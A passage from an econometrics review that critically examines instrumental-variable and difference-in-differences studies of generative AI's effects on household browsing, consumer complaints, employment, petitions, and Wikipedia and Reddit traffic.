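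A high F-statistic means that researchers have measured the first stage precisely, which they can do even for a tiny first stage if the sample is large enough. However precisely it is measured, a tiny first stage magnifies the bias from any direct effect of the instrument on the outcome.

### What households browsed before ChatGPT

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They had a language model list five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judge how many of the five ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five out of five, Google three, and Facebook and Netflix none. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites scoring four or five.

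Households that looked things up online a lot in 2021 had more to gain from ChatGPT when it arrived in November 2022, but they can't have chosen their habits with ChatGPT in mind. Blank and colleagues compared households with the same income, age group and metropolitan area, and controlled for the broad kinds of site they had visited. Most of the remaining differences between these households come from which particular sites they preferred.

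The main estimates compare browsing in 2022 and 2024 for 42,886 households. Raising exposure by one natural log unit, or nearly tripling it, raised the probability of having used ChatGPT by the end of 2024 by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised time on leisure sites by about 2.9 percent but didn't change time on productive sites, such as those for study, shopping and job hunting. Dividing the leisure effect by the adoption effect (0.029 / 0.019) gives about 1.5 on the log scale. Taken literally, this means ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 in households that adopted it because of their earlier habits.

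That figure deserves little weight because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of about a tenth to an eighteenfold increase. The finding of no change in productive browsing is just as imprecise, with an interval from a fall of almost two thirds to nearly a tripling. The results for shares of browsing time are firmer. Leisure's share rose by 30.7 percentage points, and the productive share fell by 21.5.

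Blank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT sped up productive tasks and that households spent the time they saved on leisure. They have some evidence for this. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, 80.1 percent of browsing time went to productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than in similar households that never used it. So people don't seem to use ChatGPT mainly for entertainment.

Blank and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT makes productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. To learn how households divide extra time online, they use local rainfall, which keeps people indoors, as an instrument for total browsing time. When rain gives people more time online, they increase leisure browsing more than productive browsing. Based on that pattern, the estimated rise in leisure browsing should have come with a rise of 1.02 log units in productive browsing. Productive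 browsing rose by only about 0.01 log units, and they attribute the gap to greater efficiency. The calculation depends on both the near-zero estimate for productive browsing and the estimate for leisure browsing. Both are imprecise, so the efficiency gain is much more uncertain than its published range suggests.

The instrument has an F-statistic of 104, so it is not weak in the usual sense. Exclusion is the greater worry, because dividing by the first-stage coefficient of 0.019 multiplies any direct effect of the instrument on the outcome by about 53. If leisure browsing rose by 1 percentage point more in households with nearly three times the exposure, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, that would account for about a third of the estimate.

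For example, a home computer used heavily for Quizlet and online coursework in 2021 probably belonged to a household with a student, who by 2024 may have graduated and taken up gaming. The controls for age and type of site should remove some of this effect. Blank and colleagues also found no significant difference in browsing trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, although one year is a short time to detect gradual changes such as a child growing up.

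A separate problem is that the measure of use covers only ChatGPT on a home computer. Households that look up a lot of information may also use ChatGPT on their phones, or see more AI answers in search engines. Both could change how these households spend their time without appearing in the first stage. The estimate for ChatGPT would then be too large even if AI had caused the entire change in browsing.

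### Complaints about banks

Americans who have a dispute with a bank or a credit agency can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which publishes many of the complaints and the companies' responses. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, used a program to detect AI writing in more than a million of these complaints. The share that AI had probably written or edited rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 percent in March 2024. Companies gave relief, such as a refund or a correction, in response to 49.3 percent of the complaints that AI had probably written or edited, compared with 39.9 percent of those probably written without it.

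To separate the effect of AI from the differences between complainants, Shin and colleagues used two measures of each person's zip code from before ChatGPT existed. The first was the share of households with internet access, which makes using an assistant possible. The second was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, who may benefit more from help writing in English. Using 244,407 complaints from after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 4.9 to 8.9). They controlled for the zip code's income and education, the type of complaint and a numerical summary of its content. They also concluded that people who used AI would otherwise have had worse chances than other complainants.

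The estimate is surprisingly precise for instruments of this strength. When each instrument is used alone, the first-stage coefficient is 2.7 times its standard error for internet access and 4.0 times for language. Squaring these ratios gives about 7 and 16, so internet access falls short of even the lax threshold of 10. Yet the final estimate is about 6 times its standard error, and it is almost identical whichever instrument Shin and colleagues use.

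This agreement could mean that both instruments are sound, or that neither affects the estimate much. Shin and colleagues predicted AI use with a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, and then added the prediction error to a second regression as a control for selection. Unlike dividing a reduced form by a first stage, this kind of method can derive part of its estimate from the shape of the curve, even without an instrument.

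Exclusion could also fail in several ways. People in well-connected places can look up their rights and find old bank statements without AI. Places where many people speak Spanish or Chinese at home may have different lenders, which treat complaints differently. ChatGPT may also have changed who complains, by drawing in people who would not otherwise have written. Shin and colleagues recognise this last problem, which is partly why they ran three online experiments in which a total of 1,010 participants played complaint handlers. Participants were somewhat more willing to pay compensation when ChatGPT had polished a complaint without changing its facts. Better presentation can evidently help, but the experiments can't show whether the zip-code instruments are valid.

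### Employers who encourage chatbots

Employers' policies change use far more. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. It again linked their answers to official records, this time of both earnings and hours after ChatGPT's release. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly affect, including teaching, accounting and software development. About 43 percent had an employer who encouraged the use of chatbots, and 6 percent had one who prohibited it.

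Of workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, 47 percent had used a chatbot for work, compared with 83 percent of those whose employers did. If encouragement were as good as random, about 36 percent of workers would be compliers, who use a chatbot only if encouraged. Another 47 percent would use one anyway, and 17 percent would not use one even if encouraged. The first stage is precise enough that a weak instrument is not a concern. After ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours changed no differently for encouraged workers than for others in the same occupation, so the instrumental-variable estimate, which divides that difference by 0.36, is also zero.

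Younger, more productive and privately owned firms encourage chatbot use somewhat more often, so encouragement isn't random. But these traits and firm size together explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so firms that look much alike have chosen quite different policies. These firms may still differ in something the official records don't contain, such as the quality of their managers.

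The exclusion restriction almost certainly fails to some degree. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a revised version of their paper with records up to December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard report that 61 percent of the firms that encourage chatbots also provide a company version, and 39 percent provide training. So a worker who would have used ChatGPT anyway may get a better tool and learn to use it well. Even among people who have never used a chatbot, 4 percent report extra work because of chatbots, and this is more common where employers have such initiatives.

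Humlum and Vestergaard are also more cautious about employers' policies in the revised version. In the 2025 version, they described the policies as quasi-experimental variation. In the 2026 version, they call their comparison of the policies and workers' reported benefits descriptive. They still use the policies to check their result for earnings.

That result is less vulnerable to these problems than a positive finding would be. If chatbots had raised the compliers' earnings, encouragement would have had to lower them by some other route, and by almost exactly the same amount. The large first stage also limits the bias, because dividing by 0.363 multiplies any direct effect of encouragement by less than 3. But the finding is narrow. "Use" means having used a chatbot for work at least once, and the typical user does so only every third or fourth day. The compliers are also people who would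 not have used a chatbot without encouragement, and they probably have less to gain than people who would have used one anyway.

| Study | Instrument | First stage | Estimated effect of use | Direct effects multiplied by | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, 42,886 US households | Share of 2021 browsing on sites that ChatGPT could replace | 1.9 points per log unit | Leisure browsing × 4.5; productive browsing unchanged, but imprecise | About 53 | Students leave education; households also meet AI elsewhere |
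| Shin and colleagues, 244,407 US complaints | Internet access and languages spoken in the zip code | At most about 2 points for language, going from none to all residents | Relief up 6.9 points | About 45 or more for language | Places differ in lenders and in who complains |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, 25,000 Danish workers | Encouragement by the employer | 36.3 points | No detectable change in earnings or hours | About 2.8 | Encouragement comes with better tools and training |

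### Phone contracts, languages and handsets

Free AI subscriptions offered by Indian phone companies may be a better instrument. In July 2025 Airtel, one of the country's two largest mobile operators, offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search assistant. At the end of October its rival Jio began offering 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes the stronger versions of Gemini, at first only to younger customers. For about 15 weeks, a person's choice of phone company, often made years earlier, determined whether they could get a paid assistant for free. No study seems to have used either offer as an instrument yet.

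A researcher could survey people about their phone company and their behaviour, and compare how Airtel and Jio customers changed after July. Comparing changes rather than levels matters because Airtel's customers tend to spend more on their phones and are probably richer. The researcher would need to classify people by the company they used before the announcement, since some may have switched to get the offer. The instrument must also be eligibility for the offer, not take-up, because customers had to claim the subscription and those who did were the ones who wanted it. Without survey data, a researcher could compare regions where Airtel had a large share of customers with regions where it had a small one, but India has only 22 telecom licence areas, so the estimates would be noisy.

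The bundles differ in how well they satisfy the exclusion restriction. Jio required an unlimited 5G plan, so a customer who upgraded to get Gemini could also watch more video. Google's plan also included a large amount of online storage. Airtel required no upgrade, so its offer comes closer to satisfying the restriction.

Both offers have another weakness, which is that free assistants were already available. Some people who took up Perplexity must have been using ChatGPT before. Suppose the offer raises the use of Perplexity by 10 percentage points, but 8 of those 10 points are people who have moved from ChatGPT. Then

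$$
\text{reduced form} = 0.02 \times \text{(effect of starting to use an assistant)} + 0.08 \times \text{(effect of switching)}
$$

Dividing by 0.10 gives the average effect of taking up Perplexity, which mostly reflects people swapping one assistant for another. Dividing by 0.02, the rise in the use of any assistant, gives the effect of starting to use an assistant, but only if switching between assistants has no effect. Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters faced the same problem in their 2016 study of Head Start, an American preschool programme, because about a third of the children who attended because of an offer would otherwise have gone to another preschool. An Indian survey would have to ask about every assistant a person uses and what they used before.

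Language is a second possible instrument, because assistants have worked better in some languages than in others. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model answered 85.5 percent of questions correctly on a broad exam in English and 62.0 percent on a Telugu translation. Later models have narrowed such gaps, faster for some languages than for others. A researcher could check whether speakers of a language changed their behaviour just after a new model became much better at it. Comparing speakers of different languages at a single date, as Shin and colleagues did with zip codes, is less convincing because those speakers also differ in schooling and income.

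Improving an assistant's quality attracts new users, but it also helps existing users. Their outcomes change even though their use doesn't, which violates the exclusion restriction. The same problem arises when Danish employers provide training and when Airtel upgrades people from the free version of Perplexity. If existing users outnumber new ones, most of the reduced form may come from people who are not compliers. A new model may also improve translation, search and voice typing, which people use without opening a chatbot.

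Some assistants run only on certain phones. Apple announced in June 2024 that its Apple Intelligence features would work on the iPhone 15 Pro but not on the iPhone 15. People who had bought either phone since the previous September couldn't have known this, so they didn't choose the more expensive model for its AI. They may still have been richer or keener on technology, so a study would again have to compare changes over time. The first stage is probably small, because owners of both phones could install ChatGPT and someone who wanted an assistant had little reason to wait for Apple's. Comparing owners of cheap and expensive phones across a whole country would give a larger first stage, but most of the difference between the groups would be income.

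### Looking for the other routes

The simplest placebo test for an AI assistant uses data from the years before its release. If local internet access helped consumers win disputes in ways that didn't involve ChatGPT, it should have predicted success before ChatGPT existed. Shin and colleagues checked this with 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022 and found no significant relationship between relief and either instrument.

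A placebo test like this is reassuring only if it could have detected a direct effect large enough to matter, and a rough calculation suggests it could not. Even at the peak rate of AI use, going from a zip code where nobody speaks another language at home to one where everybody does would raise AI use by about 2.2 percentage points. If AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 points, the reduced-form effect should be about $0.022 \times 6.9 = 0.15$ points. If about 40 percent of complaints succeeded, the placebo estimate for the same comparison is about 0.24 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −1.0 to 1.5. The placebo estimate is therefore larger than the expected 0.15-point effect, even though it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

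Tests on earlier years also miss any route that opened after ChatGPT's release. Data from before the release would look normal even if ChatGPT later brought new people into the complaints system, or if websites that households relied on in 2021 got worse because ChatGPT had taken their visitors.

Testing people who could not use the assistant solves this problem, because they live through the same years as everyone else. In India, for example, many people still have basic phones that can't run Perplexity. If Airtel customers with basic phones changed their behaviour relative to Jio customers with basic phones after July 2025, something other than Perplexity was responsible. The people tested must still be exposed to the other cause the researcher is worried about. Someone with a basic phone can't watch video over 5G either, so this test can't show whether Jio's bundle changed behaviour through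 its data plan. To test that, a researcher would need people who got the plan without the assistant, or who had the plan all along.

Comparing people who chose not to use the assistant is a flawed alternative, because who makes that choice depends on the setting. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the earnings of non-users at workplaces that encourage chatbots moved like those of non-users elsewhere, which counts against large direct effects of encouragement. But only about 17 percent of workers remain non-users when their employer encourages chatbots, compared with 53 percent otherwise, so the test compares the most reluctant workers with a much more ordinary group.

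A researcher can also compare instruments that would fail in different ways. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) does this to study whether remote work leads firms to adopt generative AI. Its alternative instruments for remote work give very similar estimates, and whatever might bias one would probably not bias another by the same amount. (Remote work would itself be a poor instrument for AI use, because it also changes people's commutes, their hours and how often they see colleagues.) Disagreement between instruments is harder to interpret. Each instrument has its own compliers, so two valid instruments can give different estimates because the assistant helps some people more than others.

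### How much failure can an estimate survive?

Since the direct effect is rarely exactly zero, Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed in *Plausibly Exogenous* (2012) that researchers state how large it might be. In the simplest of their methods, a researcher chooses a range for the direct effect $\gamma$ and works out the effect of use for every value in it:

$$
\beta(\gamma) = \frac{\text{reduced form} - \gamma}{\text{first stage}}, \qquad \gamma_{\min} \le \gamma \le \gamma_{\max}
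$$

Each value of $\gamma$ gives its own estimate and confidence interval, and the final interval covers all of these intervals. In the earlier example, with a reduced form of 0.5 and a first stage of 0.10, a direct effect between 0 and 0.3 means the effect of use lies between 2 and 5, before allowing for sampling error.

Researchers can also use the method in reverse, to find how large a direct effect would have to be to overturn a result. In the household study, if a one-unit rise in log exposure increased leisure browsing by just 0.2 percent through some route other than ChatGPT use, the confidence interval for ChatGPT's effect on leisure time would include zero. The rise in leisure's share of browsing is more robust, because a direct effect would have to make up roughly half of the reduced-form estimate before its confidence interval included zero. In Denmark, a direct effect of half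 a percent of earnings would shift the estimated effect of chatbot use by only 1.4 percentage points.

A placebo test is one source for the range. But if we used the interval from Shin and colleagues' test on earlier years as the range for the language instrument, AI's effect on relief could be anything from about −60 to +50 percentage points. A narrower range would need another justification, such as evidence that companies treat complaints from different zip codes alike.

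A researcher who can't defend any useful range can still report the reduced form, which needs independence but not exclusion. For Jio's customers, this would be the effect of the whole bundle, including the data plan and the storage. It wouldn't isolate Gemini's effect on its users, but a regulator deciding whether to allow such bundles may care more about the combined effect.

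## What do staggered rollouts show?

When a company releases an assistant in some countries months before others, researchers can use the countries that don't have it yet to estimate what would have happened without it. Earlier studies used towns without Fox News and colleges without Facebook in the same way. The comparison measures the effect of access, so researchers don't have to know who used the assistant or defend an exclusion restriction, but they do have to defend the assumption of parallel trends.

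Write $T$ for the group that gets the assistant first and $C$ for the comparison group. The difference-in-differences estimate is

$$
\text{DiD} = \big(\bar Y_{T,\text{after}} - \bar Y_{T,\text{before}}\big) - \big(\bar Y_{C,\text{after}} - \bar Y_{C,\text{before}}\big)
$$

In terms of potential outcomes, and ignoring sampling error, this is

$$
\text{DiD} = \underbrace{E[Y_{\text{after}}(1) - Y_{\text{after}}(0) \mid T]}_{\text{effect on the treated group}} + \underbrace{E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid T] - E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid C]}_{\text{difference in trends}}
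$$

Parallel trends means that the second part is zero, even if the groups start at very different levels. As in the Fox News study, researchers can't check this directly and can only test whether the groups moved together beforehand. (The formula also assumes that people didn't change their behaviour in anticipation of the release.)

### Petitions, with one country to compare

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. It launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October, and in Australia in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this eleven-week gap to estimate the effect of access. The main analysis covers 279,131 petitions and leaves out the six months before the October launch, when the company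 was testing the tool on an unknown share of users.

The tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. It also made petitions more alike, with their average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, rising by 0.056 from 0.240. Using a classifier they built to recognise the tool's output, Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to it.

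Readers didn't respond with more support. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The data are consistent with a small benefit or a sizeable harm. Independent raters judged the later petitions to be better written and more persuasive, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts lacked local detail, that readers suspected AI use, or that writers felt less attached to petitions they hadn't written themselves, and promoted them less. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

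They also followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. Among those who gained access in between, the odds of a comment were 25 percent lower for the second petition than for the first. The odds fell by 34 percent among people who had the tool both times, so the 25 percent drop is not good evidence that the tool did harm. Second petitions seem to do worse even without a change in access, perhaps because people whose first petition did well are more likely to write another, and they are unlikely to be as lucky the second time.

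The confidence intervals are harder to trust than they look, because Australia is the only comparison country. Suppose each country $c$ has its own shock $u_c$ during the eleven weeks, such as a scandal or a change in how Facebook ranks petitions there. Then

$$
\hat\beta = \beta + \underbrace{\bar u_{\text{US, Britain, Canada}} - u_{\text{Australia}}}_{\text{does not shrink with more petitions}} + \text{sampling noise}
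$$

Collecting a million more petitions would reduce the sampling noise but not the effect of the Australian shock. One candidate for that shock is the referendum on an Indigenous advisory body that Australia held on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the window. It may have changed what people petitioned about and how many others commented.

Corpus and colleagues calculated their standard errors by grouping the data by month, which gave 18 groups. This accounts for similarities among petitions from the same month, but not for something that sets Australia apart for the whole period. As a check, they also grouped the data by country, but four groups are too few for the usual formulas. A cruder approach is to calculate how often Australia would be the odd one out by chance. With four countries, that is one time in four, so a test based on that comparison alone could never reach the conventional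 5 percent threshold.

New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends didn't match those of the treated countries. Corpus and colleagues therefore used them only in a synthetic control, a weighted average of untreated countries built to match the treated ones before the launch. This gave similar results, though the average drew on only three countries.

Even so, the study gives strong evidence that the tool changed how petitions read. No ordinary event in Australia would lengthen American petitions by half relative to Australian ones, and the two countries' trends became parallel again once Australians had the tool. But a local event could easily have caused the 2.5-point fall in the share of petitions with comments, so the study gives only weak evidence about how well petitions did.

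### Wikipedia's missing readers: 15 percent or 5?

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search links. Google began testing them on some American searches on 22 March 2024, released them to all American users in mid-May, and extended them to six more countries, including India, Japan and Brazil, on 15 August. Publishers feared that people who read the answer would no longer visit the source.

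Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tested this on Wikipedia, which publishes its traffic. Wikipedia doesn't report an article's readers by country, so they used language as a stand-in. They compared English articles, the treated group, with the same articles in languages whose main countries didn't yet have AI Overviews. They have made this comparison in two ways, with quite different results.

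| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All page views | Visits from search engines |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese | German, French |
| Period after the launch | 22 March to 14 August 2024 | May to December 2024 |
| Model | Differences in numbers of views | Differences in proportions |
| Estimated fall | About 15% | 5.45% (German), 4.82% (French) |

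The newer outcome measure is better because AI Overviews can directly reduce only visits that start with a search. The newer period is also better because it covers months when everyone in the United States had the feature. Nearly all of the gap, however, comes from the change in the model.

Averages in an April revision of the first version show why. Daily views of English articles fell from 1,458 to 1,216, a loss of 242. Articles in the other four languages had far fewer readers, and their daily views fell from about 153 to 133. Subtracting the second loss from the first leaves about 221 views, or 15 percent of English traffic.

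This subtraction assumes that without AI Overviews an English article would also have lost about 21 views a day. That would have been 1.4 percent of its traffic, in a period when articles in the other languages lost 13.5 percent of theirs. If readership rises and falls in proportion, as seems more likely, the right comparison is a ratio:

$$
\frac{1216.2 / 1458.4}{132.7 / 153.4} - 1 \approx -0.036
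$$

With a proportional model, the fall in the German and French data is 3.6 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan got almost the same number, 3.5 percent, when they fitted a proportional model to the page views as a check. Subtracting numbers of visits in the German and French data instead gives a fall of about 14 percent. Both datasets therefore give a fall of about 15 percent by subtraction and about 3.5 percent with a proportional model.

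Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan at first preferred numbers of views because a publisher earns money from each visit, and because taking logarithms gives too much influence to articles that hardly anyone reads. But a researcher can estimate in proportions what would have happened without AI Overviews and then convert the answer into visits, as they now do. Their newer estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month from search engines to English Wikipedia.

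When two groups start at very different levels, their trends generally can't be parallel in both numbers and proportions. If both groups lose a tenth of their readers, their trends are parallel in proportions, but the larger group loses more readers. A claim of parallel trends is therefore incomplete without the scale.

The proportional model has its own weakness, because its estimates depend much more on the choice of language. The table uses the same published averages to compare English with each language in turn. The estimates are rough because the English average includes articles that don't exist in every language.

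| Comparison language | Views per article before | After | Effect on English, by subtraction | Effect on English, by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −15.0% | −8.5% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −15.9% | −7.8% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −15.3% | +14.3% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −13.5% | +35.2% |

Subtraction gives about 15 percent whichever comparison language we choose. The estimates agree because the comparison articles have so few readers that changes in their views barely affect the result, so the agreement isn't evidence of robustness. Using ratios instead gives estimates that range from a moderate fall to a large rise. Hindi articles lost 38 percent of their views even though India had no AI Overviews, so something else was clearly affecting them.

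The October data have the same problem. With Japanese as the comparison, the proportional model gives a fall of 16.53 percent, over three times the German and French figures. German and French are more plausible comparisons than Hindi, since their readers have similar holidays, school terms and news. But nobody assigned AI Overviews to English at random, and choosing between German and Japanese is a judgement. The evidence supports a fall in visits to English Wikipedia, which could be anywhere from a few percent to the mid-teens.

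### How much drift would overturn the result?

In the first version, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that English articles were already losing about half a view a day relative to the others before March 2024. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), and they treated it as negligible. But the midpoints of the periods before and after the launch are 146 days apart, so if the trend continued, it would add up to about 73 views, a third of the estimated effect.

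A second check in the same version raises a similar doubt. The fall shrank from 221 views to 58 when measured from a single reference day instead of the average of the five months before the launch.

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a better way to use such information in 2023. A pass-or-fail test on earlier trends treats a small drift as zero and a larger one as fatal. Their method instead asks how much drift after the launch it would take to overturn the result. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have opened between the groups without the treatment, counted from the last period before the launch, which is period 0. One version of the method assumes that for every period from then on,

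$$
|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar M \times \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s|
$$

In words, the gap can't move from one period to the next by more than $\bar M$ times its largest such movement before the launch. Suppose the largest earlier movement was 10 visits. With $\bar M = 0.5$, the groups could drift apart by 5 visits in the first period, 10 by the second and 30 by the sixth. The researcher widens the confidence interval to cover every such path and reports the breakdown value, which is the largest $\bar M$ at which the interval still excludes zero. The interval grows with time, so conclusions about the first month are usually safer than conclusions about the whole year.

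(Another version limits how sharply the drift can bend. Setting the limit to zero means that any earlier trend continues in a straight line. This would deal with the half-view a day in the Wikipedia data, but not with a sudden event.)

The October estimates for Wikipedia have breakdown values of 0.40 in one comparison and 0.35 in the other, so the result holds only if the drift from one period to the next after the launch stayed below about two fifths of the largest movement before it. A value of 1 would be a natural standard, because there is seldom a reason to expect the groups to be steadier after a launch than before it. The fall could still be real with a value below 1, since the method allows for drift in the worst direction in every period. But anyone defending the result has to argue that the comparison group is a good one, and can't rely on the size of the estimate.

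### Did AI Overviews help Reddit?

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied the same rollout and found an effect in the opposite direction. Some of Reddit's discussion communities are for sexual or other adult content. Google lists these among its ordinary search links but doesn't allow AI Overviews to cite them. Zhang and colleagues used them as the comparison group for 70,683 non-adult communities, and took 15 August 2024, the date of the international expansion, as the start of treatment.

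Over the following year, daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0 percent relative to adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent. In absolute numbers, both increases were more than twice as large in communities about opinions and personal experience as in those about facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI summary can tell someone the capital of France but can't replace a long discussion of what living in Paris is like, so it draws people to the discussion.

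This result and the Wikipedia results could both be right, because one study counts visits and the other counts comments. A site could lose casual readers while gaining people who want to talk. But the Reddit result holds only if adult communities are a good guide to what would otherwise have happened in ordinary ones.

They are an odd match to begin with. Before August 2024 the average adult community had 32 comments a day, compared with 105 in the average ordinary one, and many adult communities exist mainly to share pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe adult activity after the rollout as roughly flat. In their own averages, though, daily comments in adult communities fell from 32.3 to 28.8, or by 10.7 percent. That fall supplies about a quarter of the estimated effect. The other three quarters is growth in ordinary communities. (Here the choice of scale matters in the other direction,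 since comparing proportions would raise the estimate for comments from 12 percent to about 22.)

New age-check laws probably don't explain why the adult communities declined. More than twenty American states now require pornographic sites to check visitors' ages, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these laws apply only where at least about a third of a site's content is sexual, which isn't true of Reddit. People shut out of other sites may even have moved to Reddit's adult communities, which would make the estimated benefit of AI Overviews too small. The decline itself is still unexplained.

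A more serious worry is that something other than the rollout affected only the ordinary communities. The period after the rollout includes the American presidential election of November 2024 and the first six months of the new administration. People argue about politics in ordinary communities, especially those centred on opinion, so the election could explain both the overall rise in comments and the larger rise in discussion of opinions. Comments peaked in February 2025, just after the inauguration. Zhang and colleagues found that removing that month lowers the estimate only to 11.2 percent, but the data still include the election and the other months of the new administration.

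Google also began a broad update of its search rankings on 15 August 2024, the day the researchers treat as the start of AI Overviews. They know that such updates matter, and they tested for a jump around an earlier one in March that had sent Reddit many more visitors. They ran similar tests at the dates of Reddit's content deal with Google and its stock market listing. None of the three tests showed ordinary communities pulling ahead, but all three use dates before the rollout, so they can't rule out anything that began in August or later.

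The earlier trends also differed, with activity in ordinary communities already rising relative to adult communities by July 2024. Compared with July, the gap between them was significantly smaller in May and June for comments, and from March to June for the number of people commenting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the American launch in May, which could explain the May and June differences but not those in March and April. The breakdown values are 0.30 for comments and 0.50 for commenters, so these results are about as fragile as the Wikipedia result.

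A better comparison might use ordinary communities whose members mostly live in countries without AI Overviews, such as communities for German or French cities. The American election would affect them less, but most of Reddit's other changes would still affect them. The study shows that ordinary Reddit communities grew while adult ones shrank, and AI Overviews are one of several possible reasons.

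### When every group has its own date

In the studies so far, the treated groups all started on a single date, or the researchers treated them as if they had. Many rollouts reach one group after another, and researchers long analysed them with a regression that has two sets of fixed effects:

$$
Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}
$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each unit, $\lambda_t$ is a constant for each period, and $D_{it}$ is 1 once unit $i$ has the treatment. With two groups and a single start date, $\beta$ is the difference-in-differences estimate. If groups start on different dates, $\beta$ can be a badly wrong estimate of the effect, because the regression also compares groups that are just getting the treatment with groups that already have it.

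Suppose a branch's output would stay at 10 without an assistant. With one, output is 2 higher in the branch's first month and 4 higher in its second, as people learn to use it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A (assistant from month 2) | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Branch B (assistant from month 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Branch C (no assistant) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In month 2 we can compare A, which has just started, with B, which hasn't. A rises by 2 and B doesn't change, so the estimate is 2, which is correct. In month 3 B starts and both rise by 2, so comparing B with A gives an estimate of 0. The assistant has helped B, but A is still improving, and when we subtract A's rise we assume that B would have risen by the same amount without the assistant.

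The regression on A and B alone averages these two comparisons and gives $\beta = 1$, which is smaller than all three effects in the table (2, 4 and 2). The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If A's effect had grown to 8 in month 3, the regression would have given −1, although the assistant helped everyone who had it.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's solution, published in 2021, is to estimate a separate effect for each group and period and to use only untreated units as comparisons. For units that start in period $g$, the effect in period $t$ is

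$$
ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{starts in } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not yet treated by } t]
$$

With C as the comparison in month 3, this gives 4 for A and 2 for B. The researcher then averages these effects using explicitly stated weights, such as the size of each group. The average in the table is about 2.7. The method still assumes parallel trends, now between each group and the units still waiting. It also needs an untreated group in each month it estimates, so without branch C it would give no estimate for month 3, although the old regression would still produce a number.

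Corpus and colleagues used this method for their week-by-week results on Change.org, but it made no practical difference because the rollout began at the same time in all three treated countries.

### An employer that asked for less

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a staggered rollout. A large Chinese medical-device company gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an internal assistant in March 2025. Few tried it, so from the end of that month the company required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month, with a fine for repeatedly missing the target. Many people responded by sending queries just to meet the quota. Among active users, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 31 percent of all queries either repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.

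In July, after complaints, headquarters halved the target to 100 in a memo that some branches took as binding and others as a suggestion. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the study switched at once, eight switched between August and December, and fifteen kept the old target for the rest of the year. This confusion was useful for research because when someone's target fell depended on how the local personnel office interpreted the memo.

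Staff sent about 29 fewer queries a month under the lower target, a drop of 30 percent. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90 percent of the drop. Useful queries fell by fewer than 3 a month, which was not statistically significant. Gong and colleagues got these figures from the ordinary regression. They then tried a method by Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham that, like Callaway and Sant'Anna's, doesn't use branches that have already switched as comparisons. With that method, they estimated a drop of 31 queries.

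The example above would lead us to expect this small difference. Most of the switching branches moved in the same month, and the fifteen that never moved were clean comparisons throughout. Staff also cut back immediately and stayed at the lower level, so the effect grew little over time, which limited the bias. The bias is worst when effects build up slowly and few groups remain untreated, which could easily happen when people take months to learn to use an assistant.

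Sales per employee rose by about 7 percent after the switch. This result is much less certain than the one for queries, because Gong and colleagues had individual sales for only eight branches, and the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15 percent. The size of the increase is also hard to explain, since sales staff sent about 28 fewer pointless queries a month. Even at two minutes each, that saves less than an hour, or around half a percent of a working month. The requirement may have hurt sales more than the typing time suggests, since people rushed to meet it in the last days of each month, when they might otherwise have been closing deals. Or the branches that acted on the memo may have been better run and would have sold more anyway. They looked similar to the others beforehand, but with 42 branches, only large differences would be detectable.

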